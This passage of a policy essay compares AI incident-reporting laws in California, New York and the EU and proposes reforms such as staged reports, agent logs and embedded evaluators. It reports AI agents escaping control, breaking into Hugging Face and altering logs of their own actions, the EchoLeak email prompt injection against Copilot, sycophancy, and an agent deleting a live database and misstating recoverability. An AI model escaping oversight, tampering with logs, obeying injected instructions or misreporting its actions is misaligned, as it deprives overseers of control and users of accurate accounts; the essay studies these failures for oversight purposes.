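| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The national market surveillance authority | The European Commission's AI Office |
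| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Set by each member state | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act |
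| What the public sees | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 | Annual reports from the office | No duty to publish individual reports | No duty to publish individual reports |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2026 in the original Act | Legal duty from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

California's 24-hour report goes to an appropriate authority, such as the police, not necessarily the Office of Emergency Services. The state defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers do not always publish how much they used, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether the law covers a particular model.

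Under SB 53, a company must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for certain dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
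3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count.

Only the fourth category in California's definition can cover an event that has not yet hurt anyone. New York adopted that definition when it amended the RAISE Act. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of the act tied reporting to harms on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

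Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents", in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition covers more kinds of harm than California's list but leaves out near misses. Article 73 also applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems to as late as December 2027 for many uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until those rules apply, no system carries the high-risk label, so Article 73 has little practical effect.

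Most chatbots therefore fall under a different part of the Act, which requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice, published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for these reports. They include a five-day deadline, absent from Article 73, for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still report serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, and xAI signed the safety and security chapter, which contains the deadlines.

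### Which failures a company would have had to report

Most of the failures described above would not have triggered any of these rules, even if all the rules had been in force at the time. Claude's faulty answers in 2025 and 2026 injured nobody, according to the published accounts, and involved neither deception nor a catastrophic risk. The same is true of GPT-4o's flattery. If the flattery had contributed to a user's death, European rules on serious incidents might have applied. California's rules still might not have applied, because a model that pleases people too much, as its training encouraged it to, is not obviously out of its developer's control.

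Grok's antisemitic posts would not have been reportable in California either. In Europe, a regulator could argue that the posts breached duties protecting fundamental rights, but would have to identify the duty and show that the model led to the breach. Cathedral's intrusion did not reach any model weights. If it had, California's first trigger would still have required a death or an injury, whereas the European code treats the theft of weights as reportable in itself. A hostile government could therefore steal a developer's model without the developer having to report it to California, unless one of the other triggers applied.

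The death toll from the strike on Minab was more than twice California's threshold for a catastrophe. But the state's definition covers only certain kinds of danger, such as a frontier model acting without meaningful human oversight, and Amodei said that a human makes the final decision. California also exempts lawful activity by the federal government, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

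The incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face is the hardest to classify. Most people would call it a loss of control, but since nobody appears to have been injured, it did not meet the third trigger. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' deception met every condition of the fourth.

The case for reporting is fairly strong. The agents altered logs of their own actions, and developers rely on such logs to monitor their models. The exemption for evaluations should not apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and was not trying to provoke deception. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a test's scorer, not the company's safety controls, and that cheating on a test does not demonstrate a higher risk of catastrophe. The second reply seems weaker given that about 700 agents took part in the attack, but OpenAI is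 the first to decide whether it has to report.

The 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. If OpenAI discovered it on July 20, a report would have been due by August 4, three weeks before the company published its full account. If the unauthorised communication a team noticed in late May already counted as an incident, the deadline passed in June, before the attack. As with NHTSA's crash reports, a developer that monitors poorly has less to report, though carmakers at least have to act on unverified complaints.

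Anthropic's three incidents seem less likely to be reportable in California. The model that concluded it was in a simulation seems to have made a mistake rather than deceived Anthropic, and Casar's letter mentions no injuries. The European code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches fits both companies' incidents better, although the companies could dispute how far it covers models still in internal testing.

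### What happens after a report arrives

California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives, but SB 53 does not provide for a follow-up investigation. The company only has to give basic details, such as the date, why the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report.

The disclosure model gives a rough idea of how much the penalties matter. Suppose admitting an incident would cost a company $100 million, and being caught hiding it would add California's maximum penalty of $1 million. A company that considers only these costs will report the incident only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 99%. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the European maximum is €300 million, which lowers the threshold to 25% if admitting the incident would cost €100 million.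 Both thresholds leave out the loss of trust, which may matter more to a company that sells its models partly on their safety.

Article 73 requires the provider to investigate the incident itself. The provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes until it has told the authorities. This restriction protects the evidence, but the party with the most to lose still does the first analysis. The AI Office has stronger powers over general-purpose models. It can demand documents from the developer and evaluate the model, which is the closest any of the four regimes comes to an independent investigation. But the AI Office also enforces the rules, so unlike the NTSB, it cannot assure a company's engineers that its only purpose is to learn the cause.

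Congress can also investigate, but a single member cannot compel an answer. Casar's letter gave Anthropic until September 15 to provide the information it had not provided in August, but the deadline was not enforceable.

The public will learn little from the reports because California exempts them from its public records law. Unless OpenAI or the state discloses it, outsiders cannot tell whether the company reported the Hugging Face attack. The state's first annual summary is not due until January 2027, and it will combine the incidents and remove the companies' names. The summary may show that a kind of failure is becoming more common, but readers won't be able to use it to compare what a company told the state with what it told its customers. Readers of Cruise's records made that kind of comparison to discover that the company had left out that its car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet.

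Most other countries are further behind. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

Users and researchers can report faults too, and they noticed the decline in Claude before its developer could explain it. But many researchers do not know where to send what they find. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 channels for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Nine let the person reporting a flaw disclose it publicly, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Only three accepted anonymous reports, a serious gap for an employee or contractor who knows something the company left out of its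 post-mortem.

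## Arrangements that would make AI incident reports credible, timely and complete

A safe channel for insiders would have helped in only some of the driving cases. The paralegal who wrote Cruise's crash reports needed a colleague to tell him that the car had dragged the woman, and anonymity would not have helped him. The Florida Highway Patrol had the computer from the Key Largo crash but needed somebody other than Tesla to read it. These problems call for different arrangements, and aviation, computer security and banking have already tried most of the options.

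### Which failures to report

Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed a mixed system in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024). The law would require reports of some incidents, organisations could volunteer others, and members of the public could report what they had seen. In 2025 they said a compulsory report should contain the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. They count near misses as incidents, as Sidhu and colleagues point out.

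*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics wrote at the governor's request, also combined compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. But it advised the state to begin with a narrow set of harms and widen it later.

Requiring reports on only a few kinds of incident at first has practical advantages. NHTSA expects about 9,100 crash reports a year, and the reporting takes the equivalent of about nine full-time jobs across the whole industry. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could easily give more faulty answers than that in a morning, and nobody could read a report on each. But the list of reportable incidents that California eventually adopted would have missed nearly all the recent failures at AI companies, and a regulator who hears only about deaths cannot act before someone dies.

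Sidhu and colleagues want common standards for monitoring as well as a common reporting template, because a duty to report doesn't help when the company never detected the failure. They leave some awkward questions open, such as how to count incidents. If one faulty model gives the same dangerous advice to 10,000 people, a regulator could record one incident or 10,000.

Most of these authors would be satisfied with a short list of incidents that must be reported and a voluntary channel for near misses, though they would disagree about how long the list should be.

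### Marking what is known, estimated and unknown

A company that must report within hours will make mistakes, but waiting for certainty would make the report too late. Staged reporting addresses both problems by having the company file a short notice at once and fuller versions later, marking each statement as known, estimated or unknown.

Under such a rule, Waymo would have listed its car's approach speed in Santa Monica as known, because the car measured it. It would have listed the speed at which a human driver would have hit the girl as estimated. Unless it had already worked out whether a slower approach would have avoided her, it would have had to list that as unknown.

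Marking something as unknown is useful because it puts a factual claim on record. In Dye's model, managers can withhold bad news because outsiders cannot tell whether they have any. If a company says in a dated statement that it does not know whether its car moved after the impact, an investigator who later finds an earlier internal message describing the movement can prove the statement false.

The European Union's NIS2 Directive (2022) already requires organisations that run essential services to report serious cyber incidents in stages. They must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification.

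The arrangement requires the people trying to repair the fault to stop and write. It could also fail if cautious lawyers marked everything as unknown. Requiring the company to state who is investigating each unknown, and when that person expects an answer, would make it harder to keep doing this.

### A duty to correct

In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. That September, Microsoft published a post saying the key had probably leaked through a file saved when software crashed, although it had never found a crash file containing the key. In November, it admitted to a government panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board, that the post was inaccurate, but it did not correct the post until March 12, 2024. The Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024)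 records that Microsoft made the correction only after the Board repeatedly asked about its plans to issue one.

Cruise's leaders decided not to correct the company's first press statement. A duty to correct would take that decision away from them. Once a responsible employee knows that a statement is materially wrong or misleading, the company would have a day or two to tell everyone who received it and to publish the correction where the original appeared. Under this rule, Cruise would have had to call the DMV back to correct what it had said.

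A duty to correct the first account costs little to carry out, but it can be expensive in court because a correction looks like an admission. A company might respond by making its first account too vague to need correcting, which is a reason to require the labels as well. Corrections also do little for readers who keep using the original explanation.

### An investigator who can demand evidence

The Cyber Safety Review Board was the closest American equivalent of the NTSB for software. It began work in 2022 inside the Department of Homeland Security, with members from government and the security industry, and completed three reviews. The first covered a flaw in Log4j, free software that runs inside a huge number of other programs. The second covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers.

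Its third review, of the Microsoft intrusion, had the most effect. The Board concluded that the company could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". Microsoft's president told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had raised, an admission no customer could have obtained from Microsoft alone.

The Board did this without subpoena power, so it depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. Some of its members also worked for competitors of the companies under review and had to step aside. Its greatest weakness was that it existed only by executive order. In January 2025, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Board, which was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. The dismissals ended the review before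 it produced any findings.

An investigator of AI failures would therefore need a statute, subpoena power and members whom a new administration could not quickly dismiss. The removal of an NTSB member in 2025 shows that a statute gives incomplete protection. The investigator would also be expensive. Congress gave the NTSB about $140 million for 2024, and an AI investigator would have to pay for computing power to rerun large models and for engineers whom developers would want to hire away. It would depend on the developer's staff to explain the software, as the NTSB relies on staff from the companies involved under its party system, and it could investigate only a few cases.

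### Logs that explain what an agent did

Subpoenas only help if the records still exist. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) describe what an investigator would need. An agent consists of a model and a layer of ordinary software, called scaffolding, which assembles the model's inputs and passes its commands to tools such as browsers and databases. The model, the scaffolding or a tool can cause a failure, so the developer has to log the inputs and outputs of each.

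| Kind of record | Put in the incident report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and scaffolding, including the model's written reasoning, with times and anonymised identifiers |
| System | The exact model and system version, public documentation, settings that are not sensitive | Training methods, test results, and a list of what changed in each version |
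| Tools | Each tool's name and version, what it lets the agent do, whether it needs a login | What the agent attempted, how it got access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

Investigators may also want to reproduce the failure, which requires the same model version in the same environment. A developer that retires a model after an incident would have to keep a working copy.

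Ezell and two colleagues tested their list on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that security researchers found in 2025 and Microsoft later fixed. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data without the user clicking anything. Ezell and colleagues could name probable causes from the public notices, but they could not determine whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or had recognised them and complied, two faults that a developer would repair differently.

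The model's written reasoning might settle such a question, but investigators should treat it with caution because it does not always match the computation that produced the answer. Training a model not to write about cheating can also teach it to cheat without mentioning it.

Privacy is the strongest objection to keeping these records, because agents read people's email, browse from their accounts and handle their money. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage altogether. Ezell and colleagues recommend a limited default period that the developer extends when an incident needs investigating, and longer storage for riskier uses such as financial decisions. Removing names doesn't fully protect people, because other data can sometimes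 re-identify them. Some failures will be impossible to investigate because the customer chose not to keep any records.

Customers benefit from holding logs themselves. The State Department used detailed logs of mailbox access to discover the 2023 intrusion before Microsoft did. At the time, Microsoft supplied those logs only with its more expensive licences.

### Protected reports of near misses

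In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA could also punish them, so in 1976 the agency brought in NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

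Pilots, controllers, mechanics and flight attendants send NASA accounts of things that went wrong. NASA's analysts read each report, call the writer if they need more detail, and then remove everything that identifies the people involved. The FAA does not use these reports to punish those who file them. If it learns of a violation another way, it waives the penalty as long as the violation was inadvertent, the person reported it to NASA within ten days, and certain other conditions are met. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports and uses them to issue warnings.

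NASA does not verify most reports, and filing is voluntary, so nobody can calculate from the reports how often a problem occurs. Records of near misses also help prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. After an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB found in existing data from roughly the previous three years 85 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner there had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

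AI has no widely adopted equivalent, according to Sidhu and colleagues. An obvious candidate for a report would have been the unauthorised communication among OpenAI's agents that a team noticed in late May 2026, weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Copying the aviation system would require deciding whom to protect. NASA's system protects the individual who made or saw the mistake. An AI engineer who reported a mistake would usually also reveal an employer's confidential information, and would need protection from the employer more than from the government. Giving the company immunity as well would encourage it to report, but it could then file a report to escape punishment for something reckless. Aviation's exclusions, which deny immunity for deliberate conduct and for events that hurt someone, suggest a reasonable limit.

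### Looking for what the company did not report

Comparing near-miss reports and complaints with the company's own reports is also a way to estimate how much the company's reports leave out. The school bus cameras in Austin made such a comparison possible on a small scale.

Suppose that a company reports 80 incidents in a year. Users, employees and researchers report 50, of which 20 also appear on the company's list. The company has therefore reported 20 of the 50 incidents that other people noticed, or 40%. If it reported the same share of all incidents, the total is

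80 / 0.4 = 200.

The two lists together contain 110 different incidents, so about 90 are on neither.

Public health researchers use capture-recapture, a method biologists developed to count animals. In *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?*, Rosenman and colleagues (2006) compared federal statistics based on employers' records with other sources in Michigan. The federal system had missed 61% of work-related injuries and illnesses, and perhaps 68% after allowing for cases missing from every source.

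The calculation assumes that an incident on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the second. Dramatic failures tend to get onto both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. If users mostly notice rude answers while the company mostly detects security breaches, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high.

Someone also has to recognise when two reports describe the same event. Times and version numbers help, as do conversation identifiers, which OpenAI already lets users attach to complaints. Complaints also need staff to check them, because some will be mistaken and a rival may have planted others. A complaint should therefore start an inquiry, but it should not count as an incident until someone has looked into it.

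### Limits on redaction

NHTSA's rules let Tesla withhold from the public almost every narrative it filed about driver-assistance crashes. A better rule would list the facts that a company may never redact: what the system did, when, what harm followed and which version was running. The company could still withhold personal data, design details and instructions for repeating an attack. It would have to give a reason and an expiry date for each redaction, and an independent reader would see the full text.

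Security researchers already set deadlines for disclosing flaws. Google's Project Zero normally gives a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The same delay would suit an AI failure that others could exploit. But if anyone can download the model, the developer may be unable to fix the copies people already have, and 90 days would not be enough.

Trade secrets are harder to handle because they may stay valuable for years. The independent reader can confirm that a redacted passage supports the company's conclusion, but other researchers cannot check that judgement. Two AI companies began testing this arrangement in late 2026.

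### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it was not simply publishing its evidence because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, the safety lab Apollo Research, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

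The table draws on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's terms.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions | Just over eleven weeks for the first assessment |
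| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Four months |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company | Six weeks from early December |
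| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information | One training run in the first phase |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published | As the collaboration progresses |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, as Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. This is a real advance, since only weeks earlier METR had reviewed another part of Anthropic's safety reporting under terms that let the company block publication.

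A report with few redactions may come from an evaluator who saw little, because the more an evaluator sees, the more the company has to redact. Anthropic removed nothing from the earlier review, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but the reviewers had worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. In the first high-access assessment, published on November 5, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed. METR's earlier pilot with four companies does not follow this pattern. Its evaluators had access to the companies' most capable internal models, yet METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions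 noted in the text, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can see that range but not most of the evidence behind it. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers, which is a plausible reason to withhold evidence on this subject in particular. METR was free to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so its readers, like Milgrom's buyer, can at least see that something is missing.

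METR also used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own threshold for an early warning.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that private review by a trusted evaluator can replace public evidence at this stage. An auditor checks a company's accounts against settled rules, but nobody has settled how to measure the risk that an AI system will escape human control. If the evidence stays private, other researchers cannot dispute the evaluator's reasoning or develop better standards. Her argument is weaker for a single incident, because the main question is often what happened, which a neutral expert with the logs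 can answer.

Apollo Research accepted what may be the most restrictive term for incidents. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that. Under a similar rule, Cruise could have kept many of its employees' interviews out of the record.

An evaluator who already works inside the developer when something goes wrong has a large advantage. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the failure behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the failure arose much earlier in development. An evaluator with continuing access might also have known about the warning in May, which the outside reviewers of that incident could not examine.

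*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the British research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for escalating disagreements. None of the five arrangements provides that continuity. Transluce does have an escalation route, since it can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted findings. But its pilot ends after six weeks, and the details of a second round planned for 2027 are undecided. OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, although Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz welcomed the four agreements but judged that they fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as an employee.

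Anthropic has likened METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Both AI companies entered these arrangements voluntarily, and either could decline to renew them. METR and Transluce take no payment for the work, but they depend on the companies for access, and METR also acknowledges receiving free computing from several AI companies. An evaluator may worry about losing access after writing a damaging report.

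Even a legal right to stay does not guarantee independence. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that its examiners had become too deferential to the banks they supervised. Rotating evaluators would reduce that risk, but each newcomer would need months to learn the AI company's systems. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or if nobody uses their findings in decisions.

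### Penalties that grow with concealment

A fixed fine hardly changes the decision of a company with a great deal to lose, as the disclosure model showed. A fine has more effect if it grows each day from the moment a responsible employee learns the fact to be disclosed. Suppose admitting the fact costs $100 million and the fine for hiding it grows by $1 million a day. If we leave out any loss of trust, a company that would be exposed after 30 days, if at all, discloses when it thinks the chance of exposure is above 77%. The threshold falls to 50% for exposure after 100 days and 25% after 300.

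This gives a company that has already stayed silent a reason to remain silent. On day 100, its fine has reached $100 million. If it must pay the full fine, confessing costs $200 million, the same as getting caught that day, so confessing saves it nothing. If confessing halves the fine, the total falls to $150 million, and the company confesses when it thinks the chance of getting caught is above 75%. Cancelling the fine completely would lower that threshold to 50%, but would also let companies wait at no cost to see whether anyone noticed.

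The US Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of a fine for a company that discovers a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and meets several other conditions.

Penalties can also apply to the individuals who decide whether to disclose. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal inquiry by concealing a data breach. Executives can face such prosecutions even after they leave a company, which gives them a lasting reason to disclose. But employees may also respond by putting less in writing, which would leave investigators without the kind of messages that explained Cruise's conduct.

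Companies object that candour already exposes them to lawsuits, and that heavier penalties would make their lawyers even more cautious. The usual answer is to protect some statements from use in court, but it is hard to protect the analysis without hiding the facts. American hospitals have had a legal privilege for their safety analyses since 2005, and injured patients have gone to court over whether hospitals were using it to withhold ordinary records. An AI law could keep an investigator's conclusions out of trials, as Congress did for the NTSB, while leaving logs and dates available to anyone with a claim.

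### An invented case, from the first hour to the final report

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to an investor, Jason Lemkin, and its messages wrongly stated that he could not recover the data. The following case is invented but begins in much the same way.

A chain of veterinary clinics asks an AI agent to remove duplicate entries from a test copy of its patient records. At 9:04 on a Tuesday morning, the agent instead deletes 41,200 records from the live database. Nobody is hurt, so California's law would not require the developer to report this. But suppose all the arrangements above are in force.

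| Time | Who writes | Who holds the evidence | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | The clinics' administrator reports the loss and attaches the session's identifier. | The developer freezes its logs and the model version. The clinics freeze their database logs and backups. | Nobody yet |
| 24 hours | The developer's incident officer sends a first notice to the investigator and the clinics. | A neutral custodian receives copies of both sets of logs and calculates their hashes. | The clinics compare the notice with their own logs. |
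| Day 3 | The developer corrects its first public statement. | As above | The investigator compares the correction with the logs. |
| Weeks 2 to 6 | The investigator's team drafts a factual report, with engineers from the developer and the clinics. | The investigator has the full logs and access to the frozen model. | Each side can record an objection. |
| Month 2 | The reporting office sends the investigator similar complaints. | The office keeps the names of those who complained. | The investigator looks for those events in the developer's reports. |
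| Month 6 | The investigator publishes the final report. | The custodian keeps the evidence until any lawsuits end. | An independent reader reviews the redactions. |

In the first notice, the developer lists the time, the model version and the number of deleted records as known, and estimates that backups will restore 95% of the records. It lists as unknown why the agent used the live database and whether the same thing has happened to other customers. It names an engineer responsible for each question and promises answers by Friday. The developer also stops this version of the agent from deleting anything for any customer, which it can do long before anyone understands the cause.

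In a public statement drafted in a hurry that afternoon, the developer says the agent "acted on the customer's instruction to delete records". By Thursday an engineer has read the full instruction, which mentioned only the test copy. The developer then has to correct the statement on its website and write to the two trade magazines that printed it.

The investigator finds several causes. The clinics had given the agent an administrator's password that worked on both databases, and the databases had nearly identical names. The scaffolding let the agent delete any number of records without asking for confirmation. From the third step onwards, the agent's written reasoning refers to the live database as the test copy, and the agent's commands are consistent with that mistake. If the developer mentioned only the password, its account would be true but would leave out its own system's part in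 the failure.

The team then reruns the task 100 times on copies of the databases, with the same model version, settings and passwords. The agent deletes the copy of the live records in seven runs. After the team adds a confirmation step, the agent deletes it in none of another 100 runs. This is encouraging but doesn't prove the problem is fixed, because the result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

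Meanwhile the reporting office has found two earlier complaints from other customers whose agents had tried to delete live records but lacked the permission to do so. The developer had closed both complaints as support requests. They become the most important part of the final report, which recommends that the developer send every blocked deletion to its safety team.

The investigation could still fail at several points. The clinics might have chosen a contract under which the developer stored nothing. The agent might have been able to edit its own logs. Or the deleted records might have belonged to animals that came in once a year, so nobody noticed for 45 days. By then a developer with a 30-day retention limit would have erased the session, and the investigator could have learned only two things from the clinics' database: when the records disappeared and which password the agent had used.
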